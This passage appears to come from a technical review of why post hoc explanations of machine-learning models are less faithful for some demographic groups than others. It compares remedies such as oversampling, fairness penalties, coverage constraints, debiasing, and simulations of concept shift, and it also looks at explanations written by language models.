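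On MIMIC, oversampling could not shift the priorities nearly as much. Judging from the published gaps, the sexes make up roughly 55% and 45% of the test data, so balancing multiplies the smaller group's weight by only about 1.2. That would change a split only if two candidate splits were almost tied. The extra weight went to the sex with the lower fidelity in the original audit, yet the gap for the logistic regression grew. The most likely reason is instability, since the black box predicts death for only a few patients and a small change in the tree can reorder many of them.

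Oversampling also gives extra weight to the wrong groups when the largest group has the least faithful explanations, as it did for two of the eight trees in the audit. Group DRO would avoid this problem and could be applied to a GAM or another global model trained by gradient steps, but Balagopalan and colleagues did not test it.

Repeating people in the training data adds no information about how the black box behaves. A classifier trained on medical outcomes has the same problem, and collecting data on new patients with known outcomes is expensive. New data is easier to get for an explanation model, because the black box can label any input. One could generate realistic inputs resembling members of a small group and label them with the black box, much as TREPAN does when a branch of its tree contains few examples. This would reduce errors caused by a lack of data, but not errors caused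 by a shallow tree being too simple to match the black box.

### Balancing the black box's training data

In the third experiment, Balagopalan and colleagues kept the explanation methods the same but oversampled the smaller groups in the black-box models' training data. They then explained the new models with LIME, GAMs and trees. They describe no change in the selection rule, so this comparison is easier to interpret than the other two. Of the 24 mean gaps in AUROC, 11 grew, eight shrank and five stayed the same. Of the 24 mean gaps in accuracy, 12 grew, 11 shrank and one stayed the same.

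The table shows some of the larger changes in AUROC. The worst group's fidelity is the overall fidelity minus the maximum gap from average.

| Dataset and black box | Explanation | Gap, original | Gap, balanced | Worst group, original | Worst group, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAC, neural network | Tree | 5.8 points | 10.8 points | 86.1% | 69.8% |
| LSAC, neural network | GAM | 5.2 points | 9.4 points | 84.7% | 76.8% |
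| LSAC, neural network | LIME | 6.6 points | 8.6 points | 83.7% | 77.4% |
| Adult, neural network | LIME | 3.0 points | 4.6 points | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| MIMIC, logistic regression | Tree | 8.1 points | 5.8 points | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| MIMIC, logistic regression | LIME | 3.0 points | 2.2 points | 83.1% | 81.6% |

For the tree on MIMIC, balancing seems to have raised fidelity for both sexes and narrowed the gap between them. Fidelity rose by 3.5 points for the worse-served sex and from about 89.0% to 90.2% for the other. LIME's gap for the same black box also shrank, but its fidelity fell for both sexes. These changes are small compared with the standard error of the tree's original gap, about 5 points.

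All six AUROC gaps on MIMIC shrank, while five of the six on LSAC grew. On LSAC, explanations of the neural network also became less faithful overall, with the tree's AUROC falling from 91.1% to 85.2%. The logistic regression on LSAC remained as easy to imitate, with an AUROC of at least 98% for every explanation method.

Overfitting could explain this difference. LSAC has five racial groups of unequal size, so balancing repeats some students many times. A neural network can fit those students individually, which produces irregularities in its predictions that a GAM or shallow tree cannot reproduce. A logistic regression is not flexible enough to do this. On MIMIC, where the sexes are nearly equal in number, balancing creates few repeats, and the network's overall fidelity changed by less than 1 point for every method. A black box trained on balanced data may therefore be harder to explain,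 even if its predictions become fairer.

Balancing the classes, rather than the groups, had a large effect on the LSAC results. About 95% of students in the data pass the bar exam, and an ordinary black box predicted failure for less than 1%, or at most about 20 students in the test data. Balagopalan and colleagues had therefore balanced the classes when training the original LSAC black boxes. Without this step, the tree explaining the neural network had an AUROC gap of 21.7 points instead of 5.8, but an accuracy gap of 3.9 points instead of 7.4. When they also balanced the classes for the explanation models, the AUROC gaps were still 5.8 points for a tree and 6.7 for a GAM.

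### Penalties on differences between explanations

JTT and oversampling affect the gap only indirectly. Another approach is to add a difference between groups to the training objective. Dai and colleagues proposed doing this for LIME in 2021. Their objective for the explanation $E$ of a black box $B$ is

$$\min_{E} \; \mathcal{L}(B, E) + \lambda_1 \Omega(E) + \lambda_2 \, \big| \mathrm{DP}(B) - \mathrm{DP}(E) \big|,$$

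where $\mathcal{L}$ is the imitation error near the person and $\Omega$ is the complexity of the explanation. DP is the difference between two groups in how often a model gives a positive prediction. LIME's artificial copies have no true outcomes, so fairness measures that depend on those outcomes, such as equal opportunity, would not work here.

This is the published penalty closest to one on the fidelity gap. Its last term equals the absolute difference between the groups' mean residual errors, by the theorem that links demographic parity to residual errors, so opposite errors within a group can still cancel. The penalty is also zero if the explanation overstates both groups' predictions by 10 points, so the term can reward making the explanation worse for one group to match the other. The imitation error has to prevent such solutions.

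Dai and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS with a three-layer neural network, varying the number of artificial copies. They measured the same mismatch that the method was trained to reduce, averaged over everyone in the dataset, and called the results promising. They presented the results in a chart, gave no figures for the groups' fidelity, and described the proposal as a "provocation" to start a discussion. The method requires group labels and tuning of a second penalty strength, and a stronger penalty could make the explanations less faithful overall.

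Other methods change the black box instead. Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, propose the Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm (CFA), which trains a neural network to predict accurately while keeping its internal features similar for both groups. At each training step, an explanation method identifies the most important feature for each person. CFA masks that feature and compares the groups again, so the features must be similar both before and after masking. The full objective is

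$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \left(D_{\text{original}} + D_{\text{masked}}\right),$$

where each $D$ is the distance between the groups' internal features for people with the same true outcome.

In these experiments, "fidelity" means the drop in accuracy after masking the most important feature, not agreement between two models. It depends partly on the black box. If a network uses several overlapping features, masking one may change few predictions even when the explanation is correct. A group's original accuracy also limits its score, because only predictions that were correct before masking can become wrong.

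The table compares CFA with an ordinary neural network. Zhao and colleagues select the people with the highest explanation scores. The share gap is the difference between groups in the proportion selected, and the score gap is the difference in average score among those selected. Both are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Share gap, ordinary | Share gap, CFA | Score gap, ordinary | Score gap, CFA |
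|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| German credit | 4.5 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 12.9 |
| Portuguese grades | 8.7 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Mathematics grades | 9.6 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Four of the eight gaps shrank and four grew. When two earlier fairness methods were included in the comparison, CFA did not have the smallest explanation gap in any column for any dataset, but it had the best overall score on all four datasets because that score also rewards accurate predictions and small gaps in outcomes. On the German credit data, the gap in positive predictions fell from 39.8 to 7.2 points. Unlike Balagopalan and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues used the same selection rule for every method, so a difference in that rule does not explain CFA's lead. CFA's main practical limits are that it needs group labels, must run an explanation method throughout training, and cannot be used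 on a black box that someone else controls.

In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard focus on stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They average a person's SHAP and LIME explanations, then add noise to the input, replace some features with baseline values, and explain the result again. If the total change in the feature contributions averages $\Delta$, the stability score is $1/(1+\Delta)$, so a change of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8. With two groups, the stability gap is the difference in their average scores. The gap would be zero if both groups had equally unstable explanations, or if a method gave everyone the same meaningless explanation.

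Their framework, FEU, searches for models with high AUROC, a small difference in positive predictions and a small stability gap. An evolutionary algorithm tries different learning rates, training lengths and decision thresholds, then keeps the best compromises and recombines them. FEU adds no penalty to the loss. The search takes a lot of computation because every candidate requires training a network and explaining many altered inputs. With 100 people and 10 altered copies of each, for example, one candidate would need 1,100 SHAP and 1,100 LIME explanations.

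The table's results do not show that FEU's search narrows the gap more than reweighing does. Reweighing is an older method that assigns fixed weights to training examples to offset bias in the data.

| Dataset | Stability gap, FEU | Stability gap, reweighing | AUROC, FEU | AUROC, reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Portuguese grades | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
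| Mathematics grades | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Recidivism | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Reweighing matched FEU on the German credit data and had a smaller stability gap on the other three datasets. But FEU used neural networks and reweighing used logistic regressions, whose explanations tend to be more stable. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the remedy from that of the model. Popoola and Sheppard also evaluated FEU's candidates on test data during the search. If they used the same data for the final comparison, FEU's results are probably too favorable.

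*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* describes a method called Fair-REF, which achieved clearer gains, but in plausibility, not fidelity. Fair-REF trains a classifier for hateful and offensive posts to simultaneously predict the correct label, identify the words that human annotators marked as the reason for it, and make it hard for a second model to tell which demographic group a post is about. The plausibility score measures how highly an explanation ranks the marked words, with 1 as the maximum.

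Fair-REF had a higher average plausibility score than an ordinary RoBERTa model for all eight groups. The score for posts about refugees, which was one of the two lowest, rose from 0.56 to 0.60, and the score for posts about women, which was the highest, rose from 0.61 to 0.63. The gap between the highest and lowest group scores fell from 0.06 to 0.03.

Tests of the separate components suggest how this happened. Training on the marked words raised average plausibility from 0.55 to 0.58 but reduced the gap only from 0.058 to 0.052. Hiding the demographic group raised plausibility less, to 0.56, but cut the gap more, to 0.036. Doubling the weight of this second component from its standard value reduced the gap from 0.030 to 0.024 and lowered accuracy by about half a point. The most demanding requirement is probably the human annotation, since every training post needs a label, a demographic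 group and marked words.

### Constraints on who gets an interpretable decision

Hybrid interpretable models avoid the problem of imitation for some people by applying a short list of readable rules first and sending only those the rules do not cover to a black box. In one such model for COMPAS, the first rule predicts that a defendant aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend, and a random forest handles defendants whom no rule covers. For people covered by the rules, the explanation is the decision procedure itself, so its fidelity is perfect. However, subgroups may differ in how often the rules cover their members.

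In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) trained thousands of hybrid models, which use rules for some people and a black box for the rest. They used COMPAS, Adult and a large employment dataset, with groups defined by age, sex or race. For each model, they calculated the share of each group that the rules covered and measured the difference between the highest and lowest shares. In several cases the difference approached 100 percentage points, with the rules covering almost everyone in one group and almost no one in another. It tended to be largest when the rules and the black box each handled a substantial share of people.

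Their remedy is to have the algorithm reject any rule list whose coverage differs between groups by more than a chosen amount, such as 5 points. The algorithm also rejects lists that cover too few people overall, so it can't equalize coverage by sending almost everyone to the black box. One group can still lose coverage, however. If the rules cover 80% of one group and 40% of another of equal size, reducing the difference to 5 points while keeping total coverage at 60% lowers the first group's coverage to 62.5% and raises the second's to 57.5%.

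The limit substantially reduced coverage differences on new data, while accuracy changed little and rule lists grew only slightly longer. Predictions often became more equal too. Among COMPAS models whose rules covered most defendants, tightening the limit from 25 to 5 points reduced the average difference between the sexes in true positive rates from about 25 to 18 points for one of the two algorithms. Jabbar Zare and colleagues report the difference in coverage for the constrained models but not each group's coverage, so it is unclear how often a group lost access to interpretable decisions.

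Equal coverage for groups also did not make the treatment of individuals more consistent. Many people received an interpretable decision from some models and a black-box decision from others with similar accuracy, and the limit had no clear effect on how often this happened.

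## Simulations and balanced-data tests of why explanation gaps persist

A simple explanation model can be less faithful for one group even when every group has plenty of data. Suppose a black box uses two features, $x$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and $y$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. It approves members of group A when $y > 0.49 + 0.04x^2$ and members of group B when $y > 0.4 + 0.4x^2$. The boundary for group A is almost straight, while the boundary for group B curves upward at both ends. If the explanation model is a straight line, the best line for either group is flat at $y = 0.5$. Its fidelity, the share of members for whom it agrees with the black box, is 99% for group A and 90% for group B.

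Collecting more examples or reweighting the groups would not change this line, because each group already has its own best-fitting line. No straight-line explanation can bring group B's error below 10%, but a more flexible explanation model would. If each group had its own line with one bend in the middle, fidelity could reach 99.75% for A and 97.5% for B, and the gap would shrink from 9 points to about 2.

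Balagopalan and colleagues list three reasons why a simple model may imitate a black box poorly. It may belong to a different class of models (as in this example), have different training data, or use fewer features. Balancing the data addresses only the second reason, and only if the worse-served group has too few examples.

### Changing one property of the data at a time

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used simulated data to find out what causes fidelity gaps. Each dataset had 20,000 people, a binary outcome, a group attribute and two features, $C$ and $L$. $C$ had the same distribution in both groups, while $L$ tended to be higher in the group that the researchers call advantaged. They trained a logistic regression and a four-layer neural network on 70% of the data and explained the predictions for the rest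 with LIME. They repeated each experiment five times, varying one of four properties:

- **Group share.** The disadvantaged group made up between 5% and 50% of the training data.
- **Covariate shift**, a difference in features between the training data and the population. The researchers removed disadvantaged people with low values of $L$ from the training data, until the remaining values covered only 20% of the range in the test data.
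- **Concept shift.** They made $L$ relate to the outcome differently in the two groups.
- **Omitted variable.** They left $C$ out of the black box and increased its effect on the outcome.

The table gives the fidelity gap in accuracy, in percentage points, for the neural network.

| Property varied | Inputs to the network | Milder setting | More severe setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group share, 50% to 5% | Without group attribute | 0.2 | 0.2 |
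| | With group attribute | 1.1 | at most 1.6 |
| Overlap in $L$, 100% to 20% | Without group attribute | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| | With group attribute | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Concept shift, moderate to high | Without group attribute | 3.7 | 27.6 |
| | With group attribute | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Effect of $C$, 0.5 to 1.5 | Without $C$ | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| | With $C$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Increasing the disadvantaged group's share from 5% to 50% did not change the gap when the network did not receive the group attribute. In that simulation, the features predict the outcome the same way for everyone, so the network can learn what it needs about the smaller group from the larger one. A network that does receive the attribute can learn a false association between group and outcome, which is more likely when one group has few examples. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest this is why the gaps were larger when the network received the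 attribute.

Differences of about a point may not mean much, however. The group-share experiment with equal shares and the covariate-shift experiment with full overlap appear to use the same data and network, yet for the version with the group attribute, one gives a gap of 1.1 points and the other 0.18. The gaps of 4.5 and 27.6 points are much harder to attribute to chance.

### Why concept shift had the largest effect

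In the concept-shift experiment, the probability of a positive outcome is 90% when the following score is at least zero, and 10% otherwise:

$$i = 0.5C - L + 1.5AL + \beta(1-A)L - 0.2.$$

Here $A$ is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged group. After collecting terms, the coefficient of $L$ is 0.5 for the advantaged group and $\beta - 1$ for the disadvantaged group. The researchers' "low", "moderate" and "high" settings set $\beta$ to 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the disadvantaged group's coefficient is 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5. The "low" setting has no concept shift because both groups have the same coefficient. In the other two settings, a higher $L$ makes a positive outcome more likely in the advantaged group and less likely in the disadvantaged group.

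Within each group, the true boundary is still a straight line. LIME probably has difficulty because a network without the group attribute has to combine the two lines. The network can largely predict a person's group from the features, because $L - 0.3C$ centers on 0.7 in one group and 0 in the other. Given the reported spread, a cutoff halfway between these centers would assign at least 86% of people to the correct group. The network can then apply very different lines on the two sides of the cutoff. LIME fits a single linear model to altered copies of a person's data, and for some people these copies will fall on both sides of the cutoff.

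The 27.6-point gap arose even though the two groups were equally common in this experiment. Giving the network the group attribute reduced the gap to 5.9 points. Removing sex or race from a model's inputs, which developers often do to try to make it fairer, can therefore make its explanations less equal under strong concept shift. The simulations without concept shift showed the opposite effect.

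With logistic regression, which LIME can imitate closely, the explanation gap under high concept shift was at most 0.55 points, with or without the group attribute. But a logistic regression without the group attribute has only one coefficient for $L$, so it cannot fit two groups in which $L$ has opposite relationships to the outcome. The gap in predictive accuracy between the groups grew with concept shift for every black box. A simpler black box therefore made the explanations more equal, but concept shift still affected its predictions.

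The simulations cover only LIME and very few features. Mhasawade and colleagues also report the size of each gap but not each group's fidelity, so it is unclear which group had worse explanations.

### Equal numbers of men and women in the Adult data

Mhasawade and colleagues also trained black-box models on equal numbers of men and women from the Adult census data. The fidelity gap was still 4.6 to 7.8 points.

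| Black box | Sex as an input? | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Fidelity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 90.2% | 76.4% | 6.3 points |
| Logistic regression | no | 90.5% | 76.3% | 4.6 points |
| Neural network | yes | 91.1% | 78.1% | 7.8 points |
| Neural network | no | 91.5% | 78.3% | 6.7 points |

They present this as a test of concept shift, having found that the relationship between working hours and income differs by sex. The evidence for that difference is weak, since they used a significance threshold of 0.1 on a dataset of almost 49,000 people. Balancing the numbers of men and women also leaves other differences between them, such as how curved the black box's boundary is where each group's members fall. The result shows that a gap can persist in balanced data, but it does not identify the cause.

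The maximum gaps from average suggest that men again had the less faithful explanations. Men make up about two-thirds of the Adult data, so balancing the sexes in training reduced the share of the group with worse explanations. With what appears to be the usual mix of men and women, the fidelity gap was 1.7 points for a logistic regression and 8.3 points for a neural network. Compared with those figures, balancing may have widened the gap for the logistic regression and changed it only slightly for the neural network.

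Another experiment supports this interpretation, as more data on men, the worse-served group, narrowed the gap for the simpler model but did not close it. Raising men's share of the training data from 5% to 50% reduced the gap from 3.8 to 1.4 points for one version of the logistic regression and from 2.1 to 1.1 for the other. The network's gap fell by less than 1 point. (These figures are smaller than those in the table, probably because they are maximum gaps from average. The paper's discussion of the table also quotes maximum gaps from average under the name of the table's measure.)

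Leaving out a relevant feature increased the gap in the simulations, but leaving out nationality slightly reduced it on the Adult data, from 8.3 to 7.0 points for the network. The patterns found in the simulations may therefore not hold on real data, where several of these properties can vary together.

### Removing group differences from the black box

If neither model receives the group attribute, a fidelity gap can only come from differences in the groups' features. Let $s(x)$ be the rate at which the explanation model agrees with the black box for people with features $x$. The fidelity for group $g$ is then

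$$F_g = \sum_x P(x \mid g)\, s(x),$$

where $P(x \mid g)$ is the share of the group with those features. Two people with the same features get the same prediction and equally faithful explanations, whatever their groups. If every combination of features were equally common in both groups, the gap would be zero apart from chance. Balancing the number of people in each group leaves $P(x \mid g)$ unchanged. It can narrow the gap only by changing the models, and so $s(x)$.

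Balagopalan and colleagues tested two ways of reducing group differences. The first was adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to predict a person's group from the black box's prediction and the true outcome, while training the black box to predict the outcome without revealing the group. They applied this to neural networks for the law school data (LSAC) and the intensive-care data (MIMIC). The difference between groups in average prediction fell from about 14 points to 9 on LSAC and from 2 points to 0.6 on MIMIC.

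The table shows the fidelity gaps, in percentage points, before and after debiasing. For LSAC, the "before" figures come from a network trained without class balancing, because the debiased network did not use it either.

| Data and explanation | Accuracy gap, before | Accuracy gap, after | AUROC gap, before | AUROC gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAC, GAM | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| LSAC, tree | 3.9 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 7.0 |
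| MIMIC, GAM | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| MIMIC, tree | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

All four accuracy gaps fell, but the trees still had AUROC gaps of 7.0 and 4.1 points. On LSAC, the improvement came with a much worse black box. Its AUROC for predicting who passes the bar exam was 62%, compared with 83% for the class-balanced network in the main audit. Its accuracy was 92%, lower than the roughly 95% achieved by predicting that every student passes. When the researchers reduced the difference in average predictions to about 1 point, the network predicted a pass for more than 99% of students. An explanation model can imitate such a network almost perfectly for every group by always predicting a pass.

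The MIMIC network remained useful, with an AUROC of 81%, so its results are more informative. But it was already nearly fair before debiasing, and the tree's accuracy gap fell by only 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs. The debiased networks also came from a different software package, so some of the changes may not be due to debiasing.

The second test removed features that carry information about the group. On MIMIC, Balagopalan and colleagues kept 10 features with no measurable relationship to sex. Even together, these features barely predicted sex (AUROC 0.54). The accuracy gaps for GAMs and trees fell from 0.9–2.2 points with all the features to 0–0.6 points with these 10. This is the direction the formula predicts.

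However, removing most of the features also changed what the explanation models had to imitate. The new black boxes predicted death for only about 3% of patients, which left little room for an accuracy gap. A control experiment that kept 10 randomly chosen features would help separate the effect of removing group information from the effect of simplifying the black box.

The AUROC gap for the tree explaining the logistic regression remained large, falling from 8.1 points to 6.6. This does not necessarily contradict the formula, because chance alone could explain the remaining gap. With about 63 predicted deaths in the test data, the difference in AUROC between the sexes has a standard error of roughly 7 points.

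On LSAC, keeping only features unrelated to race made every model predict the same outcome for all students, so the gaps were zero but the explanations were trivial. After the researchers balanced the classes, one network predicted both outcomes with accuracy gaps of at most 0.8 points, but its AUROC was again only 62%. These tests support the idea that group differences in the features contribute to fidelity gaps, but removing those features is not a practical remedy when they are also needed for accurate predictions.

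### Perfectly balanced text

Balancing group sizes leaves the groups' features different, but text allows a stricter balance. In the GECO dataset, every sentence about a man has a counterpart about a woman that differs only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". *Gender Bias in Explainability* used two versions of GECO, with 1,610 pairs each, to test whether explanations are equally good for both genders. It also used a set of sentences about gender stereotypes and a text version of the COMPAS recidivism records. The experiments covered five language models, six explanation methods, seven measures and five runs.

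Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between male and female inputs, and 54.8% showed one of at least 0.2 standard deviations. About 5% would be significant by chance alone. Four of the seven measures assess faithfulness by altering the input. Comprehensiveness, for example, is the drop in the model's confidence when the words the explanation marks as important are removed. The other three measure how concentrated or stable an explanation is. None of the seven measures the fidelity of an imitating model.

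Biased text from the models' earlier training could have caused some of the differences. To rule this out, the researchers trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone. More than 80% of these runs still showed a significant difference. The researchers concluded that explanation methods themselves can contribute to the disparities.

A serious objection to this conclusion is that the task in GECO is to identify gender, so comparing explanations for men and women also means comparing explanations for two predicted classes. Suppose a network predicts "male" when a sentence contains a male word and "female" otherwise. Deleting "he" changes the prediction, but deleting "she" does not. Even a perfect explanation method would then get a high comprehensiveness score for male sentences and a score near zero for female ones, even with balanced data and a network that is right every time.

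If networks pick one gender as the default arbitrarily, the direction of the difference should vary between runs. Results on GECO are mixed. For gradient explanations of the pretrained GPT-2, all five runs had a significant difference in comprehensiveness. The average effect was 0.5 standard deviations in favor of female sentences, but the spread between runs was 3.3, so some runs must have favored male sentences. For FairBERTa, a model designed to reduce gender bias, the average effect also favored female sentences and was more consistent, at 2.4 with a spread of 1.0. The direction may be consistent because "her" is the female form of both "him" and "his", so a network can recognize female sentences from fewer words.

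A better check is whether the differences remain when gender is not the label. The table gives approximate shares of significant results, based on the paper's counts for each dataset.

| Data | Role of gender | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| GECO, pretrained models | The label itself | 83% |
| GECO, models trained from scratch | The label itself | 83% |
| COMPAS as text | One of several inputs | 55% |
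| Stereotypes | Determines the label together with the rest of the sentence | 48% |

The objection explains part of the result but probably not all of it, because about half of the comparisons were still significant on the other two datasets. The faithfulness measures that only partly mask words fell the most, to below 40% on COMPAS and below 20% on the stereotype data.

However, neither dataset isolates the effect of the explanation method. Men and women in COMPAS differ in other ways, such as their number of prior offenses, so a method that treats everyone alike can still produce a gap. In the stereotype data, changing the gender in a sentence always changes the correct answer. A cleaner test would use matched sentences and a task unrelated to gender, such as identifying the topic. The researchers avoided such tasks because they wanted gender to influence the predictions.

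RoBERTa, the largest model, had the fewest significant differences on COMPAS, but its reported rates for the two classes were 0% and 100%, which indicates that it gave every defendant the same prediction. The paper suggests that larger models may have smaller disparities, but as with the debiased LSAC network, the more equal explanations may instead reflect a model that has learned very little.

### Errors that follow feature values

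In their November 2026 study of explanations written by language models, Van den Bulck and colleagues generated each explanation with the person's protected attributes, such as sex and age, disclosed, withheld or changed. This let them test whether an error came from the attribute itself or from other features in the profile.

GPT-4o mini's explanations of Saudi employment decisions illustrate the method. The model correctly stated whether the most important feature helped or hurt the employee for 34% of people aged 21 to 30 and 67% of older people. Changing the younger employees' stated age to 31 to 40 left their figure almost unchanged, at 32%. In a comparison with matched attributes, the model was accurate for 31% of younger people's profiles labeled as older and 68% of profiles of people who really were older. The gap therefore came from the rest of the profile, mainly because the model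 misread work experience, which also produced the gap between men and women.

Other errors followed a similar pattern. In explanations of credit decisions, GPT-4o mini tended to present the applicant's checking account as the most important feature, regardless of the SHAP values. The checking account was in fact the top feature for 57% of men and 38% of women, and the model identified the top feature correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women. In the student data, two models sometimes invented a reason for an unfavorable prediction when the three most important features were all favorable. That combination occurred for 44% of students in poor health and 25% of those in good health. When the prompt omitted the student's health, one of the two models, Mistral Large, correctly described the direction of a feature's influence 83% of the time for students in poor health and 92% of the time for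 the others.

Withholding protected attributes did not reliably improve the explanations and sometimes made them worse. In the Saudi data, GPT-4o mini replaced an employee's true number of outside job offers with a more common value in 6 of 38 cases when it saw the protected attributes and in 20 when it did not. The accuracy of the feature values it stated for women fell from 95.6% with the attributes to 84.2% without them.

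The study found 19 significant differences in faithfulness and identified a likely mechanism for 13 of them, involving either particular feature values or the model's tendency to justify the decision. The other six remain unexplained. One of them appeared when the researchers changed only an applicant's stated age, so feature values do not account for every difference. With 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller gaps.

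The formula for group fidelity shows how much a single misread feature can matter. About 53% of the women and 26% of the men in the Saudi data had one to five years of experience, and GPT-4o mini misdescribed this feature in about 95% of cases. If it was the most important feature in all those cases, the error lowered accuracy by about 50 points for women and 25 for men, which would account for 25 or 26 points of the 33-point gap. Correcting the error for everyone would raise accuracy from 37% to about 87% for women and from 70% to about 95% for men, narrowing the gap to about 8 points without any weighting by sex.
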